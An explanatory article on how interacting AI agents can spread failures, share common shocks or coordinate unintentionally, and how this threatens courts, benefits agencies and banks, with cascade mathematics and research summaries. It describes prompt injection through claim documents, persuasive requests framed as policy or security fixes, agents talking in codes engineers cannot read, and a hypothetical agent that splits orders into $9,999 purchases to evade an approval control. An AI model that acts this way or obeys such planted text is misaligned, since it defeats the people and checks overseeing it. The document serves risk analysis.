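# Cascade failures and unintended coordination among interacting AI systems, and the stability of institutions

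## What does it mean for interacting AI systems to threaten an institution?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages, buying goods, filing documents, running code or deciding cases, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Most of the agents that companies now sell run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop. In this account, the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools that the surrounding software provides, takes in the outcome, and begins again. The paper defines a multi-agent system as a group of agents that can affect what one another do or know. Agents can do this without exchanging messages,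 for example by writing to the same calendar or the same files.

A public institution is a body with a public task and legal authority, such as a court, a benefits agency, a regulator, a central bank or an electoral office. It is stable if, under strain, it can keep doing its task, stay within the law and have its decisions accepted by the public. An institution can fail at one of these while still managing the others. For example, a benefits agency that ignores its eligibility rules in order to pay everyone on time is still providing its service, but it is no longer acting lawfully.

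Several signs of lost stability are countable:

- backlog, meaning the number of undecided cases and how long they have waited;
- downtime, the hours in which the institution cannot take in or decide cases;
- the share of decisions that a tribunal or reviewer reverses;
- withdrawal of users, when people with a valid claim stop applying;
- emergency intervention, when a minister, court or central bank suspends the normal rules.

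Each figure needs careful interpretation. A tribunal that overturns many decisions may be doing its job well, and a queue may be shrinking because people have given up.

### A benefits agency and the systems around it

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency uses an AI system to score claims, approve the plain cases and refuse or hold the rest. Claimants use their own AI agents to fill in the forms, attach evidence and draft an appeal after a refusal. A tribunal with human judges hears the appeals. A bank pays out on the agency's instruction and runs its own automated fraud checks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through a similar example and reports no known multi-agent system in social welfare. It does name cases of single automated systems that score claimants in the Netherlands, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

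Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a week and refuses 1,000. One refused claimant in ten appeals, so the tribunal receives 100 appeals a week, and it can hear 120. Then a faulty software update doubles the refusals to 2,000. Because an AI agent can draft an appeal in minutes at almost no cost, half of the refused claimants now appeal. The tribunal receives 1,000 appeals a week, so the queue grows by 880 cases a week. After ten weeks, the agency repairs the fault and appeals fall back to 100 a week. By then 8,800 cases are waiting. The tribunal can hear only 20 of them a week on top of new appeals, so clearing the queue takes 440 weeks, or more than eight years.

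A queue like this could come from five kinds of event, and people often confuse them.

In a cascade failure, a fault in one part causes faults in others, which cause more in turn. The screening system wrongly flags a group of claimants as likely frauds, and the bank's system receives the flags and freezes their accounts. Their rent payments then fail, so their agents file emergency claims, which overload the screening system further. Cutting the data link between the agency and the bank would stop the spread there. Whether a cascade dies out or grows depends on its branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes.

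A common shock affects many systems at once because they share a component. If the agency, the bank and most claimants' agents all rent the same language model, a bad update by its supplier disables them all at the same time. The failure doesn't spread from the agency to the bank, so cutting the link between them wouldn't help, though a second supplier might. Monoculture is the reliance of many actors on one model, data source or supplier.

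Unintended coordination is joint behaviour that no designer or operator intended. Claimants' agents might each find that claims filed just after midnight on the first of the month are decided faster, and all file then. Or they might all adopt the same successful wording, which the agency's fraud filter then treats as a sign of organised fraud. In both cases, no component is broken and every agent is serving its own user.

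Deliberate collusion requires people who intend to coordinate. For example, several claims-handling firms could agree to have their agents lodge thousands of weak appeals in one week to force a settlement, and an investigator would look for that agreement. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that deliberate collusion is harder to distinguish from unintended coordination when AI systems are involved, because simple algorithms have no obvious intent and because two systems can make matching decisions through a common cause as well as through communication. Matching behaviour alone therefore does not prove that there was an agreement.

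In an outside attack, a hostile party intends the damage. It might, for instance, hide an instruction in a document attached to a claim, and the agency's screening agent then carries out that instruction. An attack may start a cascade, and the agency then has to deal with both the attack that caused it and the spread of the damage.

### Where the concern came from

An older source of this worry is *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about industrial accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that two properties make some systems prone to disaster. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot make out at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that the links between parts are so fast or rigid that nobody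 can step in between one failure and the next. Where both are present, he argued, some combination of the small faults that occur in any system will eventually get past the safeguards, however careful the staff are, and extra safety devices can add more interactions. Critics replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and fast but seldom fail, which they attributed to training and organisation.

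Perrow classed welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled systems. A file can wait, a clerk can call the claimant, and a wrong decision takes weeks to cause harm. Automated screening, payment and appeal remove much of that slack. More generally, Reid and colleagues argue that a failure can spread through AI agents faster than a person can intervene, and that supervision becomes overloaded when it relies on staff escalating problems at human pace.

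Hammond and 43 co-authors applied the problem to AI in a taxonomy that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. They sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot align their actions. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some without making the others worse off. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and the term is broader here than in ordinary use because it includes cases that no developer intended. They also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of these failures. The examples in the right-hand column come from the benefits case.

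| Risk factor | Meaning | How it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A claimant's agent cannot see the score behind a refusal and appeals on the wrong ground |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or connections change the whole | A new data link to the bank turns a wrong mark into a frozen account |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour some behaviour | Claimants drop cautious agents, and aggressive ones spread |
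| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other in feedback loops | Stricter screening leads to longer filings, which lead to stricter screening |
| Commitment and trust | Parties cannot make believable promises | The agency cannot rely on an agent's word and demands all evidence twice |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents that each test one rule jointly uncover a loophole |
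| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes of attack | A hidden instruction travels from a claimant's agent to the agency's |

The three failure modes are defined in terms of goals, so simple breakdowns do not fit them well. Spreading errors, and failures that affect many systems because they share a model, appear under network effects instead.

Two small experiments in the taxonomy illustrate the evidence. In the first, on miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of the model GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle and another on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side of the road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, against 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. This shows that two competent systems can block each other, though the researchers had built in the conflict. In the second, on the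 spread of errors, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Nobody checked the text against the source between steps, and the model is several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about a present-day agency. But any chain that passes on rewritten text without the original can lose facts in the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the taxonomy, that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged.

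Five months later the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, put the central idea in a sentence: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argued this for the easiest case, where one organisation controls every agent. Even there they identify six ways to fail:

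- an agent's error passes to others that accept it unchecked;
- agents misread or lose each other's messages;
- agents with similar models share the same weakness;
- agents reinforce each other's mistakes into a false consensus;
- an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know or will do;
- agents with separate targets work against each other.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin retells one of the institute's hypothetical cases, in which one agent must keep goods in stock and another must keep cash free. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks everything as critical. The cash agent then requires a manager's approval for purchases above $10,000, and the stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent does well on its own target, but together they have disabled a financial control.

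The sentence about safe agents claims only that testing agents one at a time cannot establish that the group is safe, and a single counterexample is enough to support that. It does not address how often groups of safe agents go wrong, and the same paper acknowledged that little data on this existed from real deployments.

Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, connect this work to systemic risk, a term from finance for the possible collapse of a whole market. They widen the term to cover any event that significantly impairs a system of people and technology, or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. The risk is emergent when it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody could deduce it by examining the parts separately. A common shock, such as a supplier's outage, falls outside this definition of emergent risk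 because it would hit each system just as hard if the systems had never interacted.

The first of two scenarios assumes an electricity network in which AI agents run household devices, pool the output of many homes, balance the national grid and trade across borders. Trading agents may herd, meaning that they act alike because they copy one another or read the same signal in the same way. They may also collude tacitly, keeping prices at a harmful level without any agreement. Agents may also develop codes for communicating with each other that engineers cannot read, and a small fault that disrupts such a code could then break down the coordination on which the electricity supply depends.

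In the welfare scenario, one agency's agent wrongly rates a claimant as high-risk because of neutral-looking data, such as a postcode, that tracks ethnicity or poverty. Other agencies receive the rating without the data behind it. Their own systems learned from similar records and produce the same rating, so the agreement looks like confirmation. Inspectors concentrate on people rated high-risk and find more irregularities among them. Some of those people stop applying, which shortens the agency's queue even though the agency is failing. The administration then mistakes the fall in claims for a fall in need and cuts the budget.

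Darius and colleagues call this analysis prospective and do not claim it will come true. They did not simulate it, but drew on separate research to support each step. Their main real-world example is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that used residence and household records and could pass its risk reports to other authorities. SyRI supports the first steps, but it was a single scoring system with no population of agents adapting to one another, so the later steps remain theoretical.

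### The claim as a chain

For interacting AI systems to destabilise an institution, four things have to hold:

1. The systems interact, directly or through something they share.
2. The interaction amplifies their errors or aligns them.
3. The result reaches an institution.
4. The institution cannot absorb it.

A chain like this is less likely than any one of its links. If each of the four links held half the time, given those before it, the full chain would occur in one case out of sixteen. Repeated opportunities make the chain more likely to occur at least once. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on any day, and the days are independent, its chance of occurring at least once in a thousand days is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

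The evidence differs from link to link. Evidence on whether the systems interact comes from a 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent suppliers. They found that organisations had many agents by then but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding tools that split a task among several worker agents. Agents that dealt with customers usually passed a query on just once, and often only one was active at a time. Consumers' own agents had begun to use companies' services, which corresponds to the claimants' side of the benefits example. Consultations with selected firms can't establish how common these practices are, and they provide little evidence about public bodies.

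Amplification and alignment are easier to study because researchers can let agents interact in a simulation, as the driving and rewriting experiments did, but the results may not carry over to live systems. Evidence that automated errors reach institutions comes largely from systems without interacting agents, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt did its damage through automated decisions on welfare debts, and a Royal Commission condemned it as neither fair nor legal.

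How well an institution absorbs a disruption depends mostly on its own spare staff, its ability to work by hand, and its legal power to suspend a process. The tribunal in the example needed 440 weeks to clear its queue with 20 spare hearings a week, but would have needed fewer than 18 weeks with 500.

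## How does one failure spread through many connected AI systems?

A fault can spread between connected systems by contact, by threshold or by shifted load. Network scientists worked out the mathematics for epidemics, power grids and banks well before anyone connected AI agents, and most of it also applies to those agents. The distinction matters because an extra link always adds risk when faults spread by contact, but can also protect when they spread by threshold or shifted load.

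### Contact, threshold and load

When failure spreads by contact, one faulty neighbour can be enough to make a system fail. In the benefits example, the bank's system either accepts or rejects the agency's wrong fraud flag. Each link gives the fault a separate chance to spread, as in an infection.

In spread by threshold, a part fails only when a large enough share of its neighbours have failed. The sociologist Duncan Watts (2002), in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks*, gave each part of a random network such a threshold and then let one part fail. If the threshold is 18 per cent, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a part with five neighbours (20 per cent) but not a part with six (about 17 per cent). With fewer than about one link per part on average, the network is broken into small separate groups and a cascade cannot spread far. With more than about six, most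 parts have so many working neighbours that a single failure rarely affects them. Large cascades happen between these limits. Near the upper limit they are rare, but when one starts it takes down almost the whole network, so a long period without one is poor evidence of safety. The nearest equivalent among AI agents is an agent that doubts a claim from one colleague but accepts it once several repeat it.

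A failure can spread without any false information when a failed system's work shifts to other systems and overloads them. In *Cascade-Based Attacks on Complex Networks* (2002), Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai assumed that each part of a network can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin, and that traffic takes other routes when a part fails. Suppose ten screening agents each handle 90 claims an hour and can handle at most 99. If one stops, the other nine must take 100 each, and all of them fail. If each could handle 101, none of the nine would fail. In Motter and Lai's simulations, losing a random part usually did little harm, but losing the most heavily loaded part could break up the whole network if a few parts carried much of the traffic.

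Two networks that depend on each other are weaker than either would be alone. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models a pair in which each part needs one particular partner in the other network, as a power station needs a control computer and the computer needs electricity. Each part must also stay connected to the main body of its own network. Removing parts of the first network disables their partners in the second. Losing those partners cuts off more of the second network, which disables more of the first, and the failures continue back and forth.

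A single random network with an average of four links per part keeps a connected core until it has lost about 75 per cent of its parts. A pair of such networks that depend on each other collapses after one of them has lost about 39 per cent. The collapse is also sudden, with the working share of each network dropping from nearly a third to almost nothing. An agency and a bank create a small dependence of this type when the agency needs the bank's identity check to decide a claim and the bank needs the agency's records to check an identity.

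### The branching ratio

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the contact model to AI agents. Both are on the staff of the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They assume a large population of agents with links at random. Each agent has c links on average, and a fault crosses any one link with probability q. One faulty agent therefore causes, on average,

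β = cq

further faults. This is the branching ratio.

If β is below 1, each round of new faults is smaller than the last, and the expected total number of faulty agents, including the first, is 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). If β is above 1, the rounds can grow until there are no healthy agents left for the fault to reach.

The share S that a large outbreak affects follows from a short argument. Pick any agent. On average, β of its links would carry a fault if there were one at the other end, and a share S of those links lead to an affected agent. The expected number of faults that arrive is thus βS. If they arrive independently, the chance that none arrives is e^(−βS). The agents that no fault reaches are also the share 1 − S of the population, so

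S = 1 − e^(−βS).

Zero always solves this equation. A positive solution exists only when β is above 1, which is why the threshold lies there. For 1,000 agents with ten links each, the results are:

| Chance q that a fault crosses a link | Branching ratio β | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | about 2 on average |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | about 5 on average |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | about 10 on average |
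| 0.12 | 1.2 | about 310 in a large outbreak |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | about 580 in a large outbreak |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | about 800 in a large outbreak |

An increase in q from 0.08 to 0.12 would be hard to notice in day-to-day operation, yet it turns an incident affecting five agents into one that can affect almost a third of the population. The lower rows give the size of a large outbreak if one happens. At q = 0.15, a single random fault has about a 58 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak, and otherwise dies out after a few agents. Averaged over all starting points, a fault affects about 34 per cent of the population.

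Nagaraj and Lee then divide the population into ten equal segments with no links between them, so a fault that starts in one segment cannot leave it. At q = 0.15, the fault reaches at most about 58 per cent of the segment's 100 agents, or 5.8 per cent of the whole population. This calculation assumes that every agent still has ten links, all inside its own segment. If the operator cut the links between randomly drawn segments and replaced none of them, each agent would keep about one link, β would fall to 0.15, and no large outbreak could happen.

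The cap holds only for a single source. If an attacker plants the fault in all ten segments and succeeds in each, the failure again reaches the full 58 per cent. A defective update that reaches every segment at once has a similar effect, although this is a common shock rather than a cascade. Many sources also cause problems below the threshold. If a share g of the agents is faulty at the start, the formula becomes S = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−βS). With β = 0.8 and 20 faulty agents among the 1,000, about 83 end up affected.

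Real networks also have hubs, which the random model leaves out. Suppose that 50 agents have 100 links each and the other 950 have five. The average is still close to ten, but a fault that crosses a link is more likely to reach a hub than an ordinary agent, because so many links lead to hubs. So an agent that has just received the fault has about 53 further links on average, and the branching ratio passes 1 at q ≈ 0.02 instead of 0.10. The average number of links can therefore greatly understate how easily a fault spreads.

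Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula for S against simulations with 4,000 agents, and above the threshold the results differed by 0.005 on average. This confirms the algebra but can't confirm that AI agents behave like the model, and they describe their parameters as illustrative.

### Spread by persuasion

Technical links such as shared passwords, tools and databases are one channel. Nagaraj and Lee add a second, in which an affected agent sends a message that makes a harmful request look authorised. The recipient has no technical fault. It acts on the request with its own legitimate permissions. If each agent can message c′ others, and a recipient acts on such a message with probability p, the two channels add up:

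β = cq + c′p.

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with c = 10 and q = 0.08, a fault reaches about five agents. If each agent also messages 20 others, and one harmful request in fifty succeeds, this second channel adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 to the 0.8 from the technical links. The total is then 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches about 31 per cent of the agents, although neither channel could sustain an outbreak by itself. An operator who tested only the technical links would measure 0.8 and conclude that the population was safe.

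Segmentation has to cover both channels for the same reason. If c′p alone is 1.2, a large outbreak reaches at least 31 per cent of the agents no matter how finely the operator divides the technical network, because messages still cross the divisions.

Adding the two ratios assumes that an agent talked into a harmful action then passes on the technical fault as well as the message. If it passes on only the message, an outbreak requires one of the ratios to exceed 1 by itself, and the population in the example stays below the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee think the additive version often fits a shared workspace, where the harmful action may be writing to a file that other agents read. They also suggest that persuasion may spread between different models more easily than a technical exploit, because an exploit targets one implementation while a pretext targets a task, though they say their model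 does not prove this.

Their evidence that p is not negligible is indirect. In an earlier experiment, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models trade on coloured signals, then swapped the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Although the instructions stated the probabilities in full, about a quarter of all decisions became clear errors. The models evidently responded to presentation as well as content, but nobody was trying to persuade them, so the experiment does not give a value for p. Researchers have also shown in laboratories that a malicious instruction can make an agent copy it into the agent's own messages, and so spread without further work by the attacker.

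### Why links can both absorb and carry a shock

Under contact alone, the safest population would have no links at all. Research on banks explains why this is too simple.

Imagine a bank has capital equal to 4 per cent of its assets and has lent 20 per cent of its assets to other banks in equal parts. With four borrowers, each loan is worth 5 per cent of its assets, so a single default with nothing recovered wipes out the capital. With ten borrowers, each loan is worth 2 per cent, so the bank survives one default, but three would make it insolvent. Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, found this pattern in simulations of whole banking systems. More links made trouble less likely to spread, but when it did spread in a well-connected system, it could reach almost every bank.

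In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found that whether connections between banks contain losses or spread them depends on the size of the shock. When losses are small, a system in which every bank has claims on every other is the most stable, because the spare funds of all the banks absorb them. Once losses exceed those funds, the same system becomes one of the most fragile, because it spreads the losses to every bank. A system of weakly connected groups is then more stable.

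The protection depends on whether whatever crosses the links can be divided. Ten banks can share a loss and ten agents can share a backlog, so these results apply directly to shifted load. A false statement does not become weaker when ten agents read it, because each receives all of it. Links can still help against false statements, but only if they also carry corrections or give an agent independent information to check the statements against. Experiments have to test whether language-model agents use their links this way.

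### What experiments with language-model agents found

Early work suggested that a team's structure affects how well it withstands faulty agents. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues (2024) made individual agents produce errors in teams that wrote code, solved mathematics problems and translated text. Hierarchical teams lost less performance than teams arranged in a line or as a group of equals. Letting agents challenge what they received, or adding an inspector, recovered much of the loss.

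In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied failures that nobody had deliberately introduced. They identified 14 kinds in more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and sorted them into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. Spreading errors therefore explain only some of these teams' failures. A team can also do badly because its instructions were vague from the start.

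Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested contagion most directly in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted one false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted the agents that repeated or relied on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it. They used six common software frameworks for building groups of agents. In two, the agents pass work along a chain; in two, they report to a central hub; and in two, they all exchange messages in a mesh.

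In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up adopting the claim, even where some were reviewers or quality checkers. The claim moved along chains one step at a time. In hub frameworks, it reached all the workers as soon as the hub accepted it, and it contaminated meshes within three message steps.

In the hub frameworks, a claim that started at the hub reached all of the agents. A claim that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7 per cent of them in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other, because it could spread further only if the hub accepted it. A hub can therefore filter its workers' mistakes, but nothing similar filters the hub's own mistakes before they reach the workers.

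Xie and colleagues also fitted these runs to a contact model in which each affected neighbour gets one chance per round to pass the claim on, and an agent that has adopted the claim may later drop it. They estimated the chance of passing it on, q, at 0.92 per round in chains, 0.67 with a hub and 0.37 in meshes. The claim still spread quickly through meshes because agents heard it from several neighbours. With three affected neighbours, an agent's chance of adopting the claim in one round is 1 − (1 − 0.37)³, or about 75 per cent. Agents almost never dropped the claim. The fitted rate was 2.5 per cent per round or less.

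Chains also show that a fault can spread through a whole small team even when the branching ratio is below 1. Each agent in a one-way chain has a single onward link, so β equals q and stays below 1 even when q is 0.92. In a population of thousands this counts as safe, because the fault would reach about 12 agents on average and then stop. But in a team of five, with one attempt per link, the fault gets from the first agent to the fifth in 72 per cent of cases.

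These values of q are several times the 0.10 at which a population with ten links per agent becomes unstable, but they are probably too high for ordinary errors, because the researchers wrote the false claim into the first agent's system instructions, which language models usually treat as authoritative. When they inserted false claims as ordinary, plainly worded messages, the claims seldom reached the final product, although in one setting they did so in 47 per cent of tasks. The same kind of claim succeeded in most settings when they presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The same model can therefore have a different q depending on who appears to be speaking and how the message is worded.

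The same study reports that agents had gone through 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when the correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. This measure counts the wrong material that built up before the correction, so it rises with delay almost by definition. It shows how much work would need redoing, but not that the agents resisted the correction.

Agents also correct each other. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support from reference facts. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, a drop of about 36 per cent.

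The opposite happened in the rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 lost facts with each new version of a news article. Differences between the set-ups probably explain much of this. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues built, each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the questions concerned general knowledge that every model could supply for itself. The rewriting agents saw only the previous version of the article and could not look up the original. A benefits case is more like the article than the general-knowledge questions, because no model's training data records whether a particular claimant reported her income in March.

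Despite this improvement, accuracy against the reference facts fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the same chains. The later agents removed unsupported statements but lost or damaged some correct ones. A computer program and a language model did the scoring together, so a difference of 0.02 deserves caution.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures across 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so all nine are now at least a generation old. The tasks ranged from financial analysis and web research to repairing software. Each structure was allowed the same amount of computation. The study did not test a chain.

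| Structure | Share of tasks solved | Error amplification in the work record |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers simply joined | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central agent that checks the others | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Central agent plus direct links between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is Kim and colleagues' estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text that the agents produced while working. It does not mean that teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. A single agent already failed at 53.4 per cent of the tasks, so a team that failed at every one would have only 1.9 times as many failures. Kim and colleagues put the amplification of errors in final results at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the measure that produced the 17.2 figure had no significant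 effect of its own on success. It also does not measure errors spreading from one agent to another, because the independent agents never read each other's work and their errors went straight into the joint answer.

Errors can add up when a job succeeds only if every agent does its own part correctly. If each of n agents errs with probability e, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most n times e. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives this limit for teams without a checker. It also covers teams with a hub that detects each error with probability d, for which the limit falls to n(1 − d) times e. Four agents that each err 5 per cent of the time spoil 18.5 per cent of jobs. If the hub catches and repairs three errors out of four, the rate drops to 4.9 per cent, about the same as for a single agent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is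 doubtful when all the agents, and perhaps the checker too, run on the same model.

Kim and colleagues found that in systems where agents reviewed each other's work, factual errors fell by 22.7 per cent on average, and by 31.4 per cent in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. Central checking was especially good at restoring facts that an agent had dropped. But the share of tasks solved barely changed overall, because the messages between agents used computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

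Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate questions at the same time, the central structure solved 63.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the one before, it solved 28.2 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for a single agent. Adding direct links between workers to the central structure raised coordination failures from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent. Public administration includes both kinds of work. Collecting evidence from several registers resembles the financial task, while applying legal tests in a fixed order is closer to the planning game.

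### Measuring q outside the laboratory

The values of q in these studies come from staged experiments or are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem in their work is calibration against data from real deployments. Xie and colleagues describe their warning criterion as a theoretical aid, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

More is known about c. Reid and colleagues found that agents that deal with customers usually pass a query on just once. In that case β can't exceed 1, whatever the value of q, so contact alone would not produce a system-wide cascade. But β could exceed 1 where agents share files, case records or code repositories, because dozens of them may read the same entry.

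To measure q in a working system, an operator would need to know which outputs each agent read and whether the agent then relied on a false claim in them. Counting failures is not enough because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, three processes can produce the same rise in failures across a population: contagion, a hidden cause that all the agents share, and agents reacting to each other's behaviour. To separate these, the operator would have to vary something deliberately, such as which agents can message which others. The operator could also plant a harmless false claim in a test copy of the system and count the agents that adopt it, as Xie and colleagues did with standard frameworks.

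## How can AI systems that never communicate fail together?

AI systems that never communicate can fail on the same day, or refuse the same person, because they share a component. Suppose a benefits agency, a housing office and a bank each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of cases, or 100 people in 100,000. If all three run the same model on the same file, the model makes the same mistake three times, and the figure can reach 10 per cent, or 10,000 people. The figure is lower if the three set different cut-offs or look at different evidence.

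Both cases produce 30,000 wrong refusals. Independent errors are spread over about 27,000 people, most of whom the other two bodies still approve. With the shared model, all three bodies refuse the same 10,000 people. Testing one body at a time can't reveal the difference, because each has an error rate of 10 per cent either way.

### Why large numbers give no protection

Nagaraj and Lee apply a result from the study of bank loans to AI agents. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. At τ = 0.99, this is the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes.

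In the model, each agent's loss has two parts. The first is independent of the other agents' losses and averages μ. The second is a common shock, such as a bad model update, which occurs with probability p and adds M to every agent's loss at the same time. As the group grows, the average of the independent losses approaches μ, but the shock doesn't average out because it hits every agent at once. A large group therefore loses about μ per agent in a normal period and about M + μ per agent in a period with a shock.

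Let M = 100 and p = 0.005. The shock happens in 0.5 per cent of periods, which is half of the worst 1 per cent. It therefore adds 50 to the worst-case average, but only 0.5 to the ordinary average. In general, expected shortfall settles at

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

as long as p is no larger than 1 − τ. If p is larger, the shock fills all of the worst cases and adds the full M.

The formula does not include the number of agents. If 10,000 agents each run a separate 0.5 per cent risk of losing 100, the average loss per agent in the worst 1 per cent of periods is only about 0.7. With the shared shock, each agent's own risk is the same, but the average loss per agent in those periods is 50, so the total damage grows in proportion to the size of the group.

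Dividing the agents among several models helps less quickly than one might expect. The figures below extend the example to equal groups on separate models, each of which has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failing. They leave out μ.

| Number of models | Chance that at least one fails | Average loss per agent when one fails | Average loss in the worst 1% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 100 | 50 |
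| 2 | 1.0% | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 25 | about 25 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 10 | about 11 |

Adding a second model halves the damage from each failure but doubles how often failures happen, so the worst-case average loss stays at 50. An institution that can survive a loss of 50 but not one of 100 should still want the second model.

As in their contagion model, the parameters are illustrative rather than measured. Estimating p for a real group of agents is hard because an organisation may have seen only one group-wide failure, or none.

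### When agents respond to what the others do

Agents can make a shock worse without exchanging a message if each reacts to the others' visible behaviour. For example, a fraud screener might become stricter when it sees other agencies refusing more claims. Nagaraj and Lee write λ for the strength of this reaction. When the average harm caused by the others rises by 1, an agent's own harm rises by λ, where λ is below 1. An initial rise of 1 then brings a further rise of λ, which brings λ², and so on. These rises shrink each round, as faults do in a contained cascade, and add up to 1/(1 − λ).

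At λ = 0.5 everything doubles, so the shock's contribution to the worst-case average in the example rises from 50 to 100. At λ = 0.9 it would reach 500.

Without a common shock, this steady reaction raises the ordinary level of harm but adds no extra danger in the worst cases, because separate errors in a large group average out before the multiplier acts on them.

Less obviously, agents can also fail together when λ itself changes. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and makes independent errors, so they share no component that could fail. Suppose also that they all defer more to each other under stress, perhaps because deadlines are tight or their own evidence is thin. Their independent errors still average out to a steady μ, but the multiplier on that average rises for every agent at once. The group's harm then jumps in bad periods, even though no model has broken.

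In their illustration, μ is 0.15, stress occurs 3 per cent of the time, and λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress. Average harm is then 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in calm periods and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under stress. Harm averages 0.292 over the worst 5 per cent of periods and 0.173 overall. The agents already use different models, so model diversity would not close this gap. Separating the agents into groups that face unrelated conditions would narrow it, though a recession or a pandemic puts every group under stress together.

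We don't know whether real agents behave like this. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiments, language models without special instructions followed their own private information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals who had played the same game, which suggests a low λ. But when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they began to copy each other when copying was profitable, so λ depends partly on the operator's instructions. No experiment has tested whether λ rises under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call that assumption a conjecture.

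### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second or third model protects an institution only to the extent that the models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary mistakes in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it considered only the questions that both got wrong, since two good models often agree simply by being right. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

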